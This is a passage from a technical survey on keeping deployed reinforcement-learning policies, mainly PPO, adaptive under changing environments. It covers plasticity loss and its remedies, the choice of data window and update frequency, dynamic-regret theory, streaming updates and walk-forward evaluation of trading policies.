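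A final experiment used a real robot arm. PPO first trained a policy in simulation to reach targets. The researchers then locked the arm's base joint and continued training, either after resetting $\sigma$ once to 1.0 or with entropy bonuses of different sizes. In simulation, resetting $\sigma$ solved the new task within 100 iterations. The table shows the resulting policies' scores on the real arm, which combine position and orientation errors. Higher scores are better.

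| Training after the joint was locked | Average score over 50 targets |
|---|---|
| $\sigma$ reset to 1.0 | 0.045 |
| Entropy weight 0.01 | −0.009 |
| Entropy weight 0.001 | −0.012 |
| No entropy bonus | −0.013 |

The tests on the real arm used only one policy per method, the one with the median simulated return. The statistical tests therefore cover variation between targets, not between training runs, although 30 runs in simulation showed the same advantage. Resetting $\sigma$ both makes updates gentler and widens exploration, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. All the retraining took place in simulation. On a live robot, the same reset would cause large random movements until $\sigma$ fell again.

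### Plasticity loss with discrete actions

Grieco and colleagues write that the standard deviation can fully explain why many remedies work. But a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, as in most video games, has no $\sigma$. It turns a score for each action into a probability, and the slope of an action's log-probability with respect to any score always lies between −1 and 1, however certain the policy becomes. Its gradients therefore can't blow up in the way described above, so if that explanation held in general, PPO should not lose plasticity with this kind of policy.

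PPO loses plasticity in these tasks too. In Juliani and Ash's main experiment, an agent moves through a small maze for 100 steps, earning 1 point for each blue jewel and losing 1 for each red one. Training takes place in rounds, with 100 mazes in the first. The researchers tried three kinds of change between rounds: shuffling the input pixels, replacing the mazes with 100 new ones, or adding 100 new mazes to the old ones.

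When the pixels were shuffled or the mazes were replaced each round, a network that kept its weights did increasingly worse than one that restarted from random weights. When new mazes were added to the old ones instead, keeping the weights helped somewhat on the training mazes but hurt performance on mazes the network had not seen. The result for replacement mazes is the most surprising, because the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones and the rules of the game had not changed.

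Restarting from random weights also makes the policy's actions random again, so too little exploration may explain part of the difference. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) gives more direct evidence of damage to the network. In PPO agents trained on Atari games, the network's internal features for different states became so similar that the policy could hardly act differently between them. Around the same time, probability ratios fell far below PPO's clipping range, probably because an update for one state also changes the policy in other states with nearly identical features, and clipping does not undo that change. The agents also became worse at fitting new targets, and they did not recover with further training.

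Shrinking noise therefore explains the ant well but is not a general explanation of plasticity loss in PPO. The ant was also the main evidence for some popular remedies, which makes it important to test them elsewhere. Juliani and Ash compared a range of remedies on their mazes:

- L2 regularisation helped under all three kinds of change. So did a version that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero, and a method that shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise.
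- Giving only the network's last layer new random weights failed under all three.
- Plasticity injection, which adds a new trainable output layer on top of the old one, did worse than no remedy at all.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, restored learning on the training mazes but gave inconsistent results on new ones. Combining it with a pull towards the starting weights worked on both.

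Most of the failed methods had worked in off-policy reinforcement learning, so a method's success with another algorithm is weak evidence that it will help PPO. Several also have to be applied at the moment of change, which a live system may not be able to detect.

### A critic that knows when it is unsure

The remedies so far treat all of the policy's experience alike. Evidential PPO, the version with an uncertainty-estimating critic that Akgül and colleagues tested on walking robots, tries to respond to the change itself. Its critic has four outputs: a mean $\omega$ and three others, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which together set the variance of the prediction:

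$$\text{Var}[V] = \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The first part is randomness that more data would not remove. The second is uncertainty from a lack of relevant experience, and it shrinks as $\nu$ grows. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\nu = 4$, the two parts are 1 and 0.25. The researchers argue that higher uncertainty after a change raises the critic's training loss, which keeps its gradients from shrinking to zero.

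The uncertainty also guides exploration. The algorithm adds a bonus to each action's advantage in proportion to the standard deviation of the estimate:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{UCB}} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] + \kappa \sqrt{\text{Var}[\hat{A}]}$$

Suppose one action has an estimated advantage of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Adding $\kappa = 0.5$ standard deviations to each estimate gives adjusted advantages of 0.55 and 0.70, so PPO shifts towards the less certain action. An entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, regardless of how uncertain the advantage estimates are.

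The table compares the average returns with this bonus to those given earlier for PPO and for the evidential critic alone, with 15 runs per task. It also includes a version of PPO based on *No Representation, No Trust*, which limits how far each update can change the network's internal features. The two exploration versions differ in whether they treat errors in the advantage estimates as correlated or independent.

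| Algorithm | Changing friction | Joints losing and regaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PPO with limits on feature changes | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| Evidential critic only | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| Evidential critic and exploration (correlated) | 2,962 | 2,781 |
| Evidential critic and exploration (independent) | 2,908 | 2,828 |

On average, adding both the critic and the exploration bonus raised returns by more than 20% on the friction tasks and about 30% on the joint tasks. The gains varied between tasks, and when both of the ant's back legs weakened, adding the exploration bonus gave a slightly lower return than using the critic alone. The added computation was negligible.

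Akgül and colleagues did not check whether the critic's uncertainty estimates were accurate, so it is unclear whether the method works for the reason they propose. They also report that the method is sensitive to $\kappa$ and to the strength of the critic's regularisation. The bonus depends on total variance, so it also favours actions whose results are just random. That may do little harm to a simulated robot, but most of the uncertainty in a market is randomness, so a trading policy could spend a lot of money on exploration from which it learns nothing.

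### Changing the optimizer

L2 regularisation pulls weights towards zero, which can go too far, as it did with the ant. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, argue for a different target. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input in some directions and shrinks it in others. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, $s_i$. If they differ widely, a learning rate low enough for the most stretched directions is too low for the others. The researchers therefore penalise any departure from 1:

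$$\sum_i \left(s_i^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The penalty is 0 for a layer that preserves the size of every signal and about 9.6 for one that doubles signals in one direction and halves them in another. It acts on the weights directly, so it can move a dead unit's weights even when the unit gets no gradient from the task. The AdamO optimizer applies this correction separately, keeping it out of Adam's running averages.

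Rosseau and colleagues tested AdamO with PPO on four simplified Atari games. The agent cycled through the games 20 times, with 15 million steps per game and 1.2 billion steps in total, and the input channels changed order at every switch. Standard PPO gradually lost its ability to learn. AdamO maintained performance through all 20 cycles and added a few percent to the running time. These games have discrete actions, so the result is further evidence that plasticity loss in PPO does not require a shrinking $\sigma$, and that a change to the weights alone can prevent it.

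Lyle and colleagues take a more selective approach. They hold the size of the weights constant to control the effective learning rate, and raise the rate temporarily when the network has to replace what it learned earlier. The increase can follow a fixed schedule or start when the CUSUM test, applied to the training loss, signals a change, though the alarm can again be late or false. The increase has to be temporary because a high rate helps the network discard old features but prevents the fine adjustments needed for good performance.

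### Noisy data and gradual change

Live data are usually noisier than simulated data, and noise can affect plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to the observations of three simulated robots and trained them with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. On the two harder tasks, noise sped up the loss of plasticity. Periodically giving the networks new random weights helped, and it helped more as the noise increased. On the easiest task, the noise kept the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling early on a simple behaviour.

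In the worst case, a four-legged robot with very noisy observations, the critic's predictions grew out of control, a more serious failure than the gradual loss of plasticity. These results are only weak evidence about PPO, which trains its critic differently and has no replay buffer full of early data. Still, they suggest that a team should check whether the critic's predictions are growing out of control before blaming a loss of plasticity.

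Most of these experiments change the task abruptly, which may exaggerate the problem. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks in which every image got a new random label. When the labels changed all at once, an ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each transition took 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Splitting the transition into two large steps helped only a little. They argue that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so ordinary training can track them, whereas a large change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution.

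Liu and Mou studied only supervised learning. Gradual environmental change offers less protection in PPO, because the policy's own learning keeps changing the data. The ant collapsed even on a floor with constant friction. Slow drift is probably easier on a PPO network than sudden shifts of the same total size, but long training can still make the network worse at learning.

### When an old regime returns

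A network that stays plastic can still forget what it learned in earlier regimes. In the two-regime example, a policy that had mastered regime A lost about 4,700 points over its first three batches after the switch to B. If it later masters B, so that it follows only 5% of the time, and A then returns, it has to learn A again from scratch. By symmetry, it loses another 4,700 points. Over ten such switches, it loses about 47,000 points in total.

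Keeping a copy of the old weights would greatly reduce the loss. After A returns, the policy takes 20 episodes on average to try "follow", and the reward of +1 then shows that A is back. Loading the saved policy at that point would cut the loss over the same three batches to about 325 points, mostly from the 5% of choices that the saved policy gets wrong. This works well here because there are only two regimes and a single reward is enough to tell them apart. With gradual drift, there may be no clear moment to save or load a copy.

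Replaying old data is another common remedy, but PPO needs data from its current policy. A third approach protects the weights themselves. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered earlier:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda_{\text{E}}}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ is an estimate of the weight's importance based on squared gradients, and $\lambda_{\text{E}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the others change more freely.

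This conflicts with some remedies for plasticity loss. Rosseau and colleagues point out that resetting inactive units discards what they learned, which may be needed when an old situation returns. For example, a unit that helps only on icy floors could appear useless all summer and be reset before winter.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* compares methods that protect old learning with methods that restore plasticity when change is gradual and old conditions can return. Its main experiments used TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and varied the body mass of four simulated robots along a noisy sine wave. The methods that protect old learning did better, and continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on plain TD3. In the ant experiment, by contrast, continual backpropagation helped PPO. The difference could come from the gradual change, which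 would fit the findings of Liu and Mou, or from the algorithm.

The study's own method stores what it learns at several speeds. It keeps a chain of up to nine copies of the same weights. Ordinary training changes only the first copy, and each copy then moves slightly towards its neighbours:

$$\Delta m_k = \frac{1}{C_k}\Big[\,p_k\,(m_{k-1} - m_k) + p_{k+1}\,(m_{k+1} - m_k)\Big]$$

Here $m_k$ is the $k$-th copy and $\Delta m_k$ is its change in one step. $p_k$ sets how strongly that copy and the one before it pull on each other, and $C_k$ is larger for later copies, which makes them change more slowly. The chain behaves like a row of water tanks joined by pipes, each tank bigger than the last. A change has to last to get past the first few copies, and it reaches the rest gradually. Those copies later pull the first one back towards what worked over a longer period.

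The researchers applied the chain to successor features, which predict what the agent will encounter rather than predicting reward directly. A separate set of weights turns these predictions into expected return. This combination did best when the changes in mass were severe. When the changes were mild, applying the chain to TD3's ordinary predictions of return generally worked better. Larger networks without the chain still did worse on the humanoid robot, so the gain doesn't come from the extra weights alone. The method ran more slowly than the alternatives and could become unstable when combined with Adam, which PPO usually uses.

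In an additional comparison, standard PPO earned lower returns than the combined method as the robots' masses changed, even though PPO collected more data from parallel environments. This suggests that clipping each update does not protect a policy enough when the environment keeps changing. The comparison is weak evidence that forgetting caused the gap, because the methods differ in many other ways and the study did not test PPO with the same chain of slow copies.

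## How often should the policy be updated, and on how much past data?

If a team updates a deployed policy often on recent data, the policy adapts quickly to changes but also responds to noise. Updating it rarely on a long history makes it steadier but slower to react.

### Four update schemes

| Scheme | Data behind the current policy | Lag after a change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
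| Frozen | Everything collected before deployment | Never catches up | Keeps following rules that no longer hold |
| Retrained from scratch at intervals | A chosen window of past data | The wait for the next retraining, the training time, and the time it takes new data to dominate the window | Too little data for a new network, or too much from an old regime |
| Warm-started at intervals | Data since the last update, plus what the old weights retain | The same wait and training time, but often less new data | Old habits persist, and the network may have lost plasticity |
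| Updated continuously | The latest batch or step, plus what the weights retain | One batch and however many updates the policy needs | Noisy updates, forgetting, and bad policies that go live before anyone checks them |

The length of the data window can delay adaptation more than the retraining schedule does. Suppose a trading policy makes one decision a day in the two-regime example. Every 63 trading days (a quarter), the team retrains it from scratch by replaying the last 252 days (a year). Regime B replaces A just after a retraining. At the next retraining, only a quarter of the data come from B, so "follow" still averages +0.5 and the new policy chooses it. A quarter later, the average is 0. Only the third retraining, nine months after the change, produces a policy that stays out, and the team may have lost 189 points by then. A warm start on the latest quarter alone could correct the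 policy after three months, if 63 days of data are enough.

Training time adds to the lag. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a real environment changes with elapsed time, including while the agent trains. If training takes a week, the policy is a week out of date when it is first used.

Infrequent warm starts can also turn slow drift into sudden jumps, because the data change a lot between updates. Liu and Mou's supervised-learning results, described earlier, are therefore an argument for updating a little at a time.

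### How long should the window be?

A simple estimation problem shows the trade-off. Suppose the average reward for "follow" drifts by $\delta$ per step, and each observed reward includes noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A program estimates the current average from the last $w$ rewards. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/w$. But the rewards are about $w/2$ steps old on average, and the true value has moved by about $\delta w/2$ in that time. The expected squared error is therefore about

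$$E(w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \left(\frac{\delta w}{2}\right)^2$$

The error is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{w^2} + \frac{\delta^2 w}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the best window is about 27 steps, which gives a squared error of 0.055. A window of 10 gives 0.10, mostly from noise, and a window of 100 gives 0.26, mostly from drift.

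The estimate also gets older between updates. The next table shows the average squared error when the program uses the best window but recalculates the estimate only at intervals.

| Drift per step | Best window | Update every step | Update every 10 steps | Update every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 126 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

Waiting 100 steps between updates makes the error more than nine times as large with the faster drift, but adds only 0.01 to the error with the slower drift. Updating more often therefore helps little once the interval is much shorter than the window.

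Continuous updating also has an effective window of past data, although nobody sets it directly. If a learner moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new reward, older rewards count for less and less. Setting $\alpha = 2/(w+1)$ gives the estimate the same noise, and the rewards behind it the same average age, as averaging the last $w$ rewards. A window of 27 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.07. PPO's learning rate and batch size also affect how quickly new learning replaces old, but no simple formula converts them into a window.

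The same cube-root rule applies to more complex learners. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes it for classifiers whose flexibility is measured by their VC dimension, $\nu$. If the data distribution drifts by at most $\Delta$ per step, the best window is proportional to $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. A classifier with 1,000 times the VC dimension needs a window ten times longer, so it lags further behind the drift.

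### After an abrupt shift

The formula for $w$ assumes steady drift. After a single jump, the data from before it do not become misleading gradually. They are all wrong by the same amount. If the average reward jumped by $J$ and the program has seen $m$ rewards since, a window longer than $m$ has a squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \left(J\,\frac{w-m}{w}\right)^2$$

Suppose "follow" has dropped from +1 to −1, so $J = 2$, and ten rewards have arrived since. A window of 27 rewards still contains 17 from before the drop and has a squared error of 1.62. Using only the ten new rewards gives 0.10, so the program should discard everything older.

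If the jump is small, discarding old data can be a mistake. With $J = 0.2$, the window of 27 has an error of 0.053, about half the error from using only the ten new rewards. The two windows have the same error when $J$ is about 0.4. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier result by Pesaran and Timmermann that data from before a break can still be informative for economic forecasts.

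The size of a jump is hardest to judge just after it happens. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that it may be easy to find the date of a recent break but hard to estimate its size, because few observations have arrived since. In the example, an average of ten rewards has a standard error of 0.32, so the program could not reliably tell a jump of 0.4 from no jump.

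Short windows also leave out rare conditions. The same work gives the example of the financial crisis, when forecasters' estimation windows were too short to include past turbulence. A policy trained only on recent calm markets has the same weakness.

### Choosing the window from the data

The drift rate is usually unknown, but an algorithm can still choose a reasonable window of past data. Mazzetto and Upfal's method starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the latest $r$ observations with the latest $2r$. If the two sets differ by more than noise would explain, it stops and uses $r$. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift.

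In the drifting-reward example, the averages over $r$ and $2r$ rewards differ by about $0.005r$ because of drift, and noise gives the difference a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2r}$. If the algorithm stops when the difference exceeds two standard deviations, it will usually get past $r = 32$, where the drift contributes 0.16 and the threshold is 0.25. At $r = 64$ the drift contributes 0.32 and the threshold is 0.18, so it will usually stop there. The squared error with a window of 64 is 0.12, about twice the minimum. (The published threshold is more cautious than this one.)

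Li and colleagues developed a related method for forecasting large financial losses. It picks the longest window whose forecasts on recent data are not significantly worse than those of shorter windows, using a significance threshold set by repeatedly resampling the data. On real market data, it reacted faster than fixed windows to the 2008 crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and its total forecast loss was lower, but it did not perform best in every simulation. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports a similar benefit for economic forecasts. In simulated data with abrupt or smooth changes, choosing the window cut forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full history.

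These methods predict quantities that do not depend on the learner's choices. A PPO policy, however, affects which data it collects, so even a recent window can contain almost no examples of actions the policy rarely takes.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

How much reward must any learner lose in a changing environment? Researchers study this first in bandits, which are problems with several actions but no states, like the two-regime example. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ at step $t$. Dynamic regret compares the learner with an ideal player who always knows the best current action:

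$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\right)\right]$$

Here the variation budget introduced earlier is an upper limit, $V$, on the total change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\left|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)\right| \le V$$

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) proved that with $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest worst-case regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor that depends on $\log K$.

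The lower limit comes from a deliberately difficult environment in which the best action is redrawn at random every $D$ steps. The best action is better than the others by only about $1/\sqrt{D}$, too little to detect reliably in $D$ steps, so the learner loses about $\sqrt{D}$ per period and $T/\sqrt{D}$ overall. Each of the roughly $T/D$ switches uses about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the budget $V$, so $T/D^{3/2}$ cannot exceed $V$. The shortest allowed period is therefore about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a total loss of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

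Besbes and colleagues nearly match this limit with a simple algorithm that discards all past data and restarts at fixed intervals. With two actions, $V = 3$ and 5,000 steps, it restarts about every 157 steps. In their simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) showed that periodic restarts, a sliding window and gradual discounting of old data all achieve the best possible growth rate.

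The restart interval, like the best window derived earlier, is proportional to $(V/T)^{-2/3}$, where $V/T$ is the average drift per step, so both get shorter as drift increases. The regret per step is proportional to $(V/T)^{1/3}$, which shrinks towards zero if the environment eventually settles down. If the drift continues at a constant rate, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and in the worst case even the best learner has constant regret per step.

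A few abrupt changes are easier to handle than continual drift. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give a method called MASTER whose regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\ V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\right\}$$

where $L$ is the number of stationary periods. Over a million steps with one switch and $V = 1$, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 1,400, while $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.) MASTER doesn't need to know $L$ or $V$ in advance. It runs copies of a learning algorithm on several timescales and restarts when their results suggest a change. According to Wei and Luo, earlier methods with a fixed window, restart interval or discount rate achieved at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in problems more complex than bandits, or about 12,600 here. This supports detecting an abrupt change over forgetting at a constant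 rate.

### From bandits to decision processes

In an MDP, actions also affect later states, so both the rewards and the transitions can change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give each its own budget, $B_r$ for rewards and $B_p$ for transitions. Ignoring logarithms, the regret of their sliding-window algorithm grows at most as $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, where $B$ is the sum of the two budgets. This bound also rises with the number of states and actions and is proportional to the environment's diameter. The diameter is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states hardest to connect, in the worst version of the environment.

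A sliding window alone can fail in this setting. If it covers a change, it may combine transitions from different periods into an environment that never existed. Cheung and colleagues show that some states in this imaginary environment can appear to be as many steps away as there are steps in the window, even if every state was always easy to reach. The learner then plans badly, so they have it consider a wider range of possible transitions than the data strictly support.

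For MDPs with fixed-length episodes, MASTER improves the growth rate to the one Wei and Luo found for bandits. For endless runs, it achieves this rate only if the learner knows the diameter or the amount of change. If the learner knows neither, MASTER adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$.

### What the theorems leave out

MASTER's regret bound grows at a good rate, but its constants are very large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion steps. A robot making 20 decisions a second would need about two years to take that many. MASTER's regret guarantee is no better than the trivial limit of 1 point per step until the run exceeds 400 trillion steps. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, methods based on standard change detection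 did consistently better than MASTER.

The learners in these theorems are also much simpler than PPO with a neural network. The theorems assume either finite sets of states and actions or rewards and transitions with a known linear structure. Their algorithms explore systematically and lose only their estimates when restarted. A restarted neural network has to relearn how to walk, which can take millions of steps, and one that continues from old weights may have lost plasticity. The bounds don't account for the relearning time or the loss of plasticity.

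The variation budget counts the largest change in any state or action, including ones that a good policy never visits. Wear in a part that a robot's task never uses would count toward the budget without affecting the robot's reward. The bounds can help show how the update interval should scale with the rate of change, but we can't calculate the interval for a real PPO policy from them.

### The argument for never stopping

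Behdin and colleagues argue that many teams should not choose a retraining date at all. Their argument, published in June 2026, has three steps:

1. Most real environments are too complex for an agent to represent fully, or to learn fully in the time available. No policy it can reach will therefore be the best in every situation to come.
2. Many deployed systems still receive a reward signal, so they can tell how well they are doing.
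3. An agent in this position can keep improving by learning from the reward, so the best agent never stops learning.

Some problems don't need continual learning. A checkers program that has provably solved the game, for example, has nothing left to learn. But in earlier work, an agent that kept adjusting did better than one that settled, even in a stationary environment, because the agent could not observe the full state. An agent with limited capacity can specialise in its current situation and then adapt when that situation changes.

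The argument is convincing for the best possible learner but less so for any particular algorithm, because an unstable learner may do worse than a frozen policy even when a better learner would keep improving. Under the definition used in the argument, whether the best agent ever stops learning also depends on its learning rule and the policies it can represent.

The Rusting Pendulum experiment, described earlier, illustrates the harm of freezing the policy. Rust brakes the pendulum by adding a term $-b_t\dot\theta_t$ to its acceleration at each step, where $\dot\theta_t$ is the angular velocity. The coefficient $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of time, with added noise of standard deviation 0.02. The reward is minus the sum of three penalties: the squared angle from upright (in radians), a tenth of the squared angular velocity and a thousandth of the squared torque. It is 0 for a pendulum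 balanced upright without torque and about −9.9 for one hanging motionless.

The learner chose among seven torques, used a fixed step size of 0.1, and estimated values with a simple linear model instead of a neural network. Across 30 runs, it stayed close to the best possible performance while its frozen copies fell behind. Behdin and colleagues present the results only as curves, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state. They say tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap.

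This design tests what happens when learning stops, but it does not compare continuous learning with retraining the policy on recent data at a well-chosen interval. A linear model also avoids many of the problems that make long PPO training unstable.

### Does retraining already solve the problem?

One objection is that teams already adapt by retraining. Behdin and colleagues agree that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, especially if the system triggers it automatically, but they object that people usually decide when to retrain, and performance declines until they do. The disagreement is then mostly about how often to retrain and who or what triggers it. The drift calculation suggests that neither side is right in general, because waiting 100 steps did a lot of harm when the reward drifted by 0.01 per step and almost none when it drifted by 0.001.

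There is also some evidence that pausing updates can help. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that forecasts future values, updates its policy for a while, and then holds it fixed until the next forecast. The paper derived an upper limit on the agent's dynamic regret and found that some pausing lowers the part of that limit caused by change in the environment. Pausing may help because an agent that keeps moving towards a forecast can commit too early to a change whose timing is uncertain. In a stationary environment, the limit is lowest without any pause.

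A lower upper bound on regret doesn't guarantee lower regret. This bound also resets accumulated change to zero when the pause begins, which may account for some of the advantage. Lee and colleagues also ran experiments on two simulated robots with changing rewards, using soft actor-critic instead of PPO, and found that updating all the time did not always give the highest return. Their version usually beat the ordinary algorithm, but it also forecast future values, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pausing. For PPO, these results are a reason to test several update intervals, including long ones.

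### When rewards are late or missing

The case for continuous learning also depends on the reward. Behdin and colleagues make it only for deployments where the reward is measured, and they add that the reward must be reliable. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner can have extensive instruments to score its work in a factory but gets only occasional feedback in a home. A failing sensor can also corrupt the reward, so that every update trains the policy on bad data.

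They are more optimistic about late rewards, because an agent can learn from changes in its own predictions before the outcome arrives. This is risky for PPO after a regime shift, because a critic from the old regime can give a bad action a positive score, as the example of buying and selling later showed.

Delayed rewards also limit the benefit of frequent updates. If rewards arrive 100 steps late and the average reward drifts by 0.01 per step, the delay alone makes every estimate wrong by about 1, however often the program updates it. The lender that waits years to learn whether a loan was repaid would gain little from updating its policy every hour, unless it finds an earlier signal that predicts repayment.

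### Learning from every step

The fastest possible schedule, called streaming reinforcement learning, is to update the policy after each step and then discard the data. This removes the wait for a batch, but a single step gives a very noisy estimate of how the policy should change. In September 2026, Vitchutripop and colleagues tested whether this method could adapt simulated robots that had already learned their tasks with PPO.

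Their streaming algorithm calculates the critic's one-step error $\delta_t$ after each action. It also keeps an eligibility trace $z$, a fading record of how recent predictions and actions depended on each weight, so that a reward can affect the weights behind earlier actions. The update adds $\alpha\delta_t z$ to the weights. To prevent a single surprising step from wrecking the policy, the optimizer limits the step size:

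$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta_t|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1}\right)$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and $\kappa$ is a setting. Under this rule, the changes to all the weights in a network add up to at most $1/\kappa$ per step, however large the error. An adaptive version also scales each weight's change by the recent size of its updates, much as Adam does.

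The main tests used a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal. After 500,000 steps of further training under the original conditions, the researchers locked a leg, moved the goals to a new area or changed the floor's friction, then continued training for another 1.5 million steps. Every 10,000 steps, they paused learning and measured the success rate over 50 episodes. The table gives the highest success rate, with the average over the whole adaptation period in brackets, both as percentages averaged over five runs.

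| Method | Locked leg | Moved goals | Changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with batches | 41 (11) | 6 (1) | 0 (0) |
| PPO with batches, without the extra 500,000 steps | 49 (16) | 9 (1) | 4 (0) |
| Streaming with Adam | 19 (8) | 11 (3) | 3 (0) |
| Streaming with limited steps | 94 (64) | 81 (31) | 42 (11) |
| Streaming with the adaptive version | 97 (75) | 66 (18) | 37 (10) |
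| Adaptive version with layer normalisation | 86 (54) | 85 (44) | 68 (28) |

Streaming with limited steps did far better than PPO in all three tests. The averages matter more than the peaks in live use, because a deployed robot has to act throughout its recovery. The peak is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it overstates how well the policy is likely to do at any given time. With moved goals, the best method peaked at 85% but succeeded only 44% of the time on average. At 20 decisions a second, the adaptation period would last about 21 hours.

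The experiment doesn't show that updating at every step caused the improvement, because the successful streaming methods also used a different optimizer and eligibility traces. Streaming with Adam, which lacked both, did worse than PPO on the locked leg and about as badly as PPO on the other tests. The experiment didn't include PPO with batches and a similar limit on step size. The friction test is also hard to interpret, because the reported coefficient fell from 0.3 to −1.8 and a real floor cannot have negative friction.

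Streaming was less successful when robots had to handle objects. The settings that worked for walking made these policies unstable even before anything changed, so the researchers had to retune the settings extensively. In the cube-pushing task, the initial recovery faded, as described earlier. When a humanoid robot had to carry a box with some joints stuck or weakened, the best method raised the success rate from 8% to a peak of 25%, with an average of 12%.

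All the tests took place in simulation, and each involved a single abrupt change. The original conditions never returned, so the results don't show how much the robots forgot while they adapted.

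## What does rolling evaluation measure?

Rolling evaluation is meant to show whether updates to a deployed policy help. Unlike experimenters working in a simulator, the team running the policy usually doesn't know when the environment changes or what it changes to. The two main procedures for rolling evaluation are walk-forward and test-then-train evaluation.

### Walk-forward evaluation

Walk-forward evaluation repeats four steps:

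1. Choose a training window, a validation window just after it and a test window after that.
2. Train a policy on the training window, using the validation window to choose settings and decide when to stop.
3. Freeze the policy, run it through the test window and record its score.
4. Move all three windows forward and start again.

*AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) used this procedure to test a PPO policy that trades the shares in a stock index. The portfolio is market-neutral, meaning that its purchases and short sales (bets on falling prices) have equal value, so movements of the whole market roughly cancel out. The windows were as follows.

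| Test window | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2010 – June 2013 | July – December 2013 | January – June 2014 |
| 2 | January 2011 – December 2013 | January – June 2014 | July – December 2014 |
| 3 | July 2011 – June 2014 | July – December 2014 | January – June 2015 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 22 | January 2021 – December 2023 | January – June 2024 | July – December 2024 |

The test windows cover eleven years without gaps or overlaps. Each test window can serve as the validation window for the next test, because by then it is in the past.

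Belyakov gave the network new random weights before each training run and repeated every run with nine random seeds, so the results for one stock index come from 198 different policies. Their average score measures the procedure of training on three years of data, choosing settings on the next six months, trading for six months and repeating, rather than the performance of any single policy. Belyakov did not test how a policy performs when it is left running for years without retraining.

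A long training window delays adaptation. If the regime shifted on 1 January 2014, data from the new regime would first enter the training data a year later, for the third test window. They would not make up half of the training data until the test window that starts in January 2016.

A team can shorten this lag by choosing its settings first and then retraining on the training and validation data together. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer et al., 2025) describes a procedure that includes this step, used for a series of public automated trading competitions.

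Belyakov's policy also has a recurrent memory, so its walk-forward score combines the effects of that memory and of retraining.

### Test-then-train evaluation

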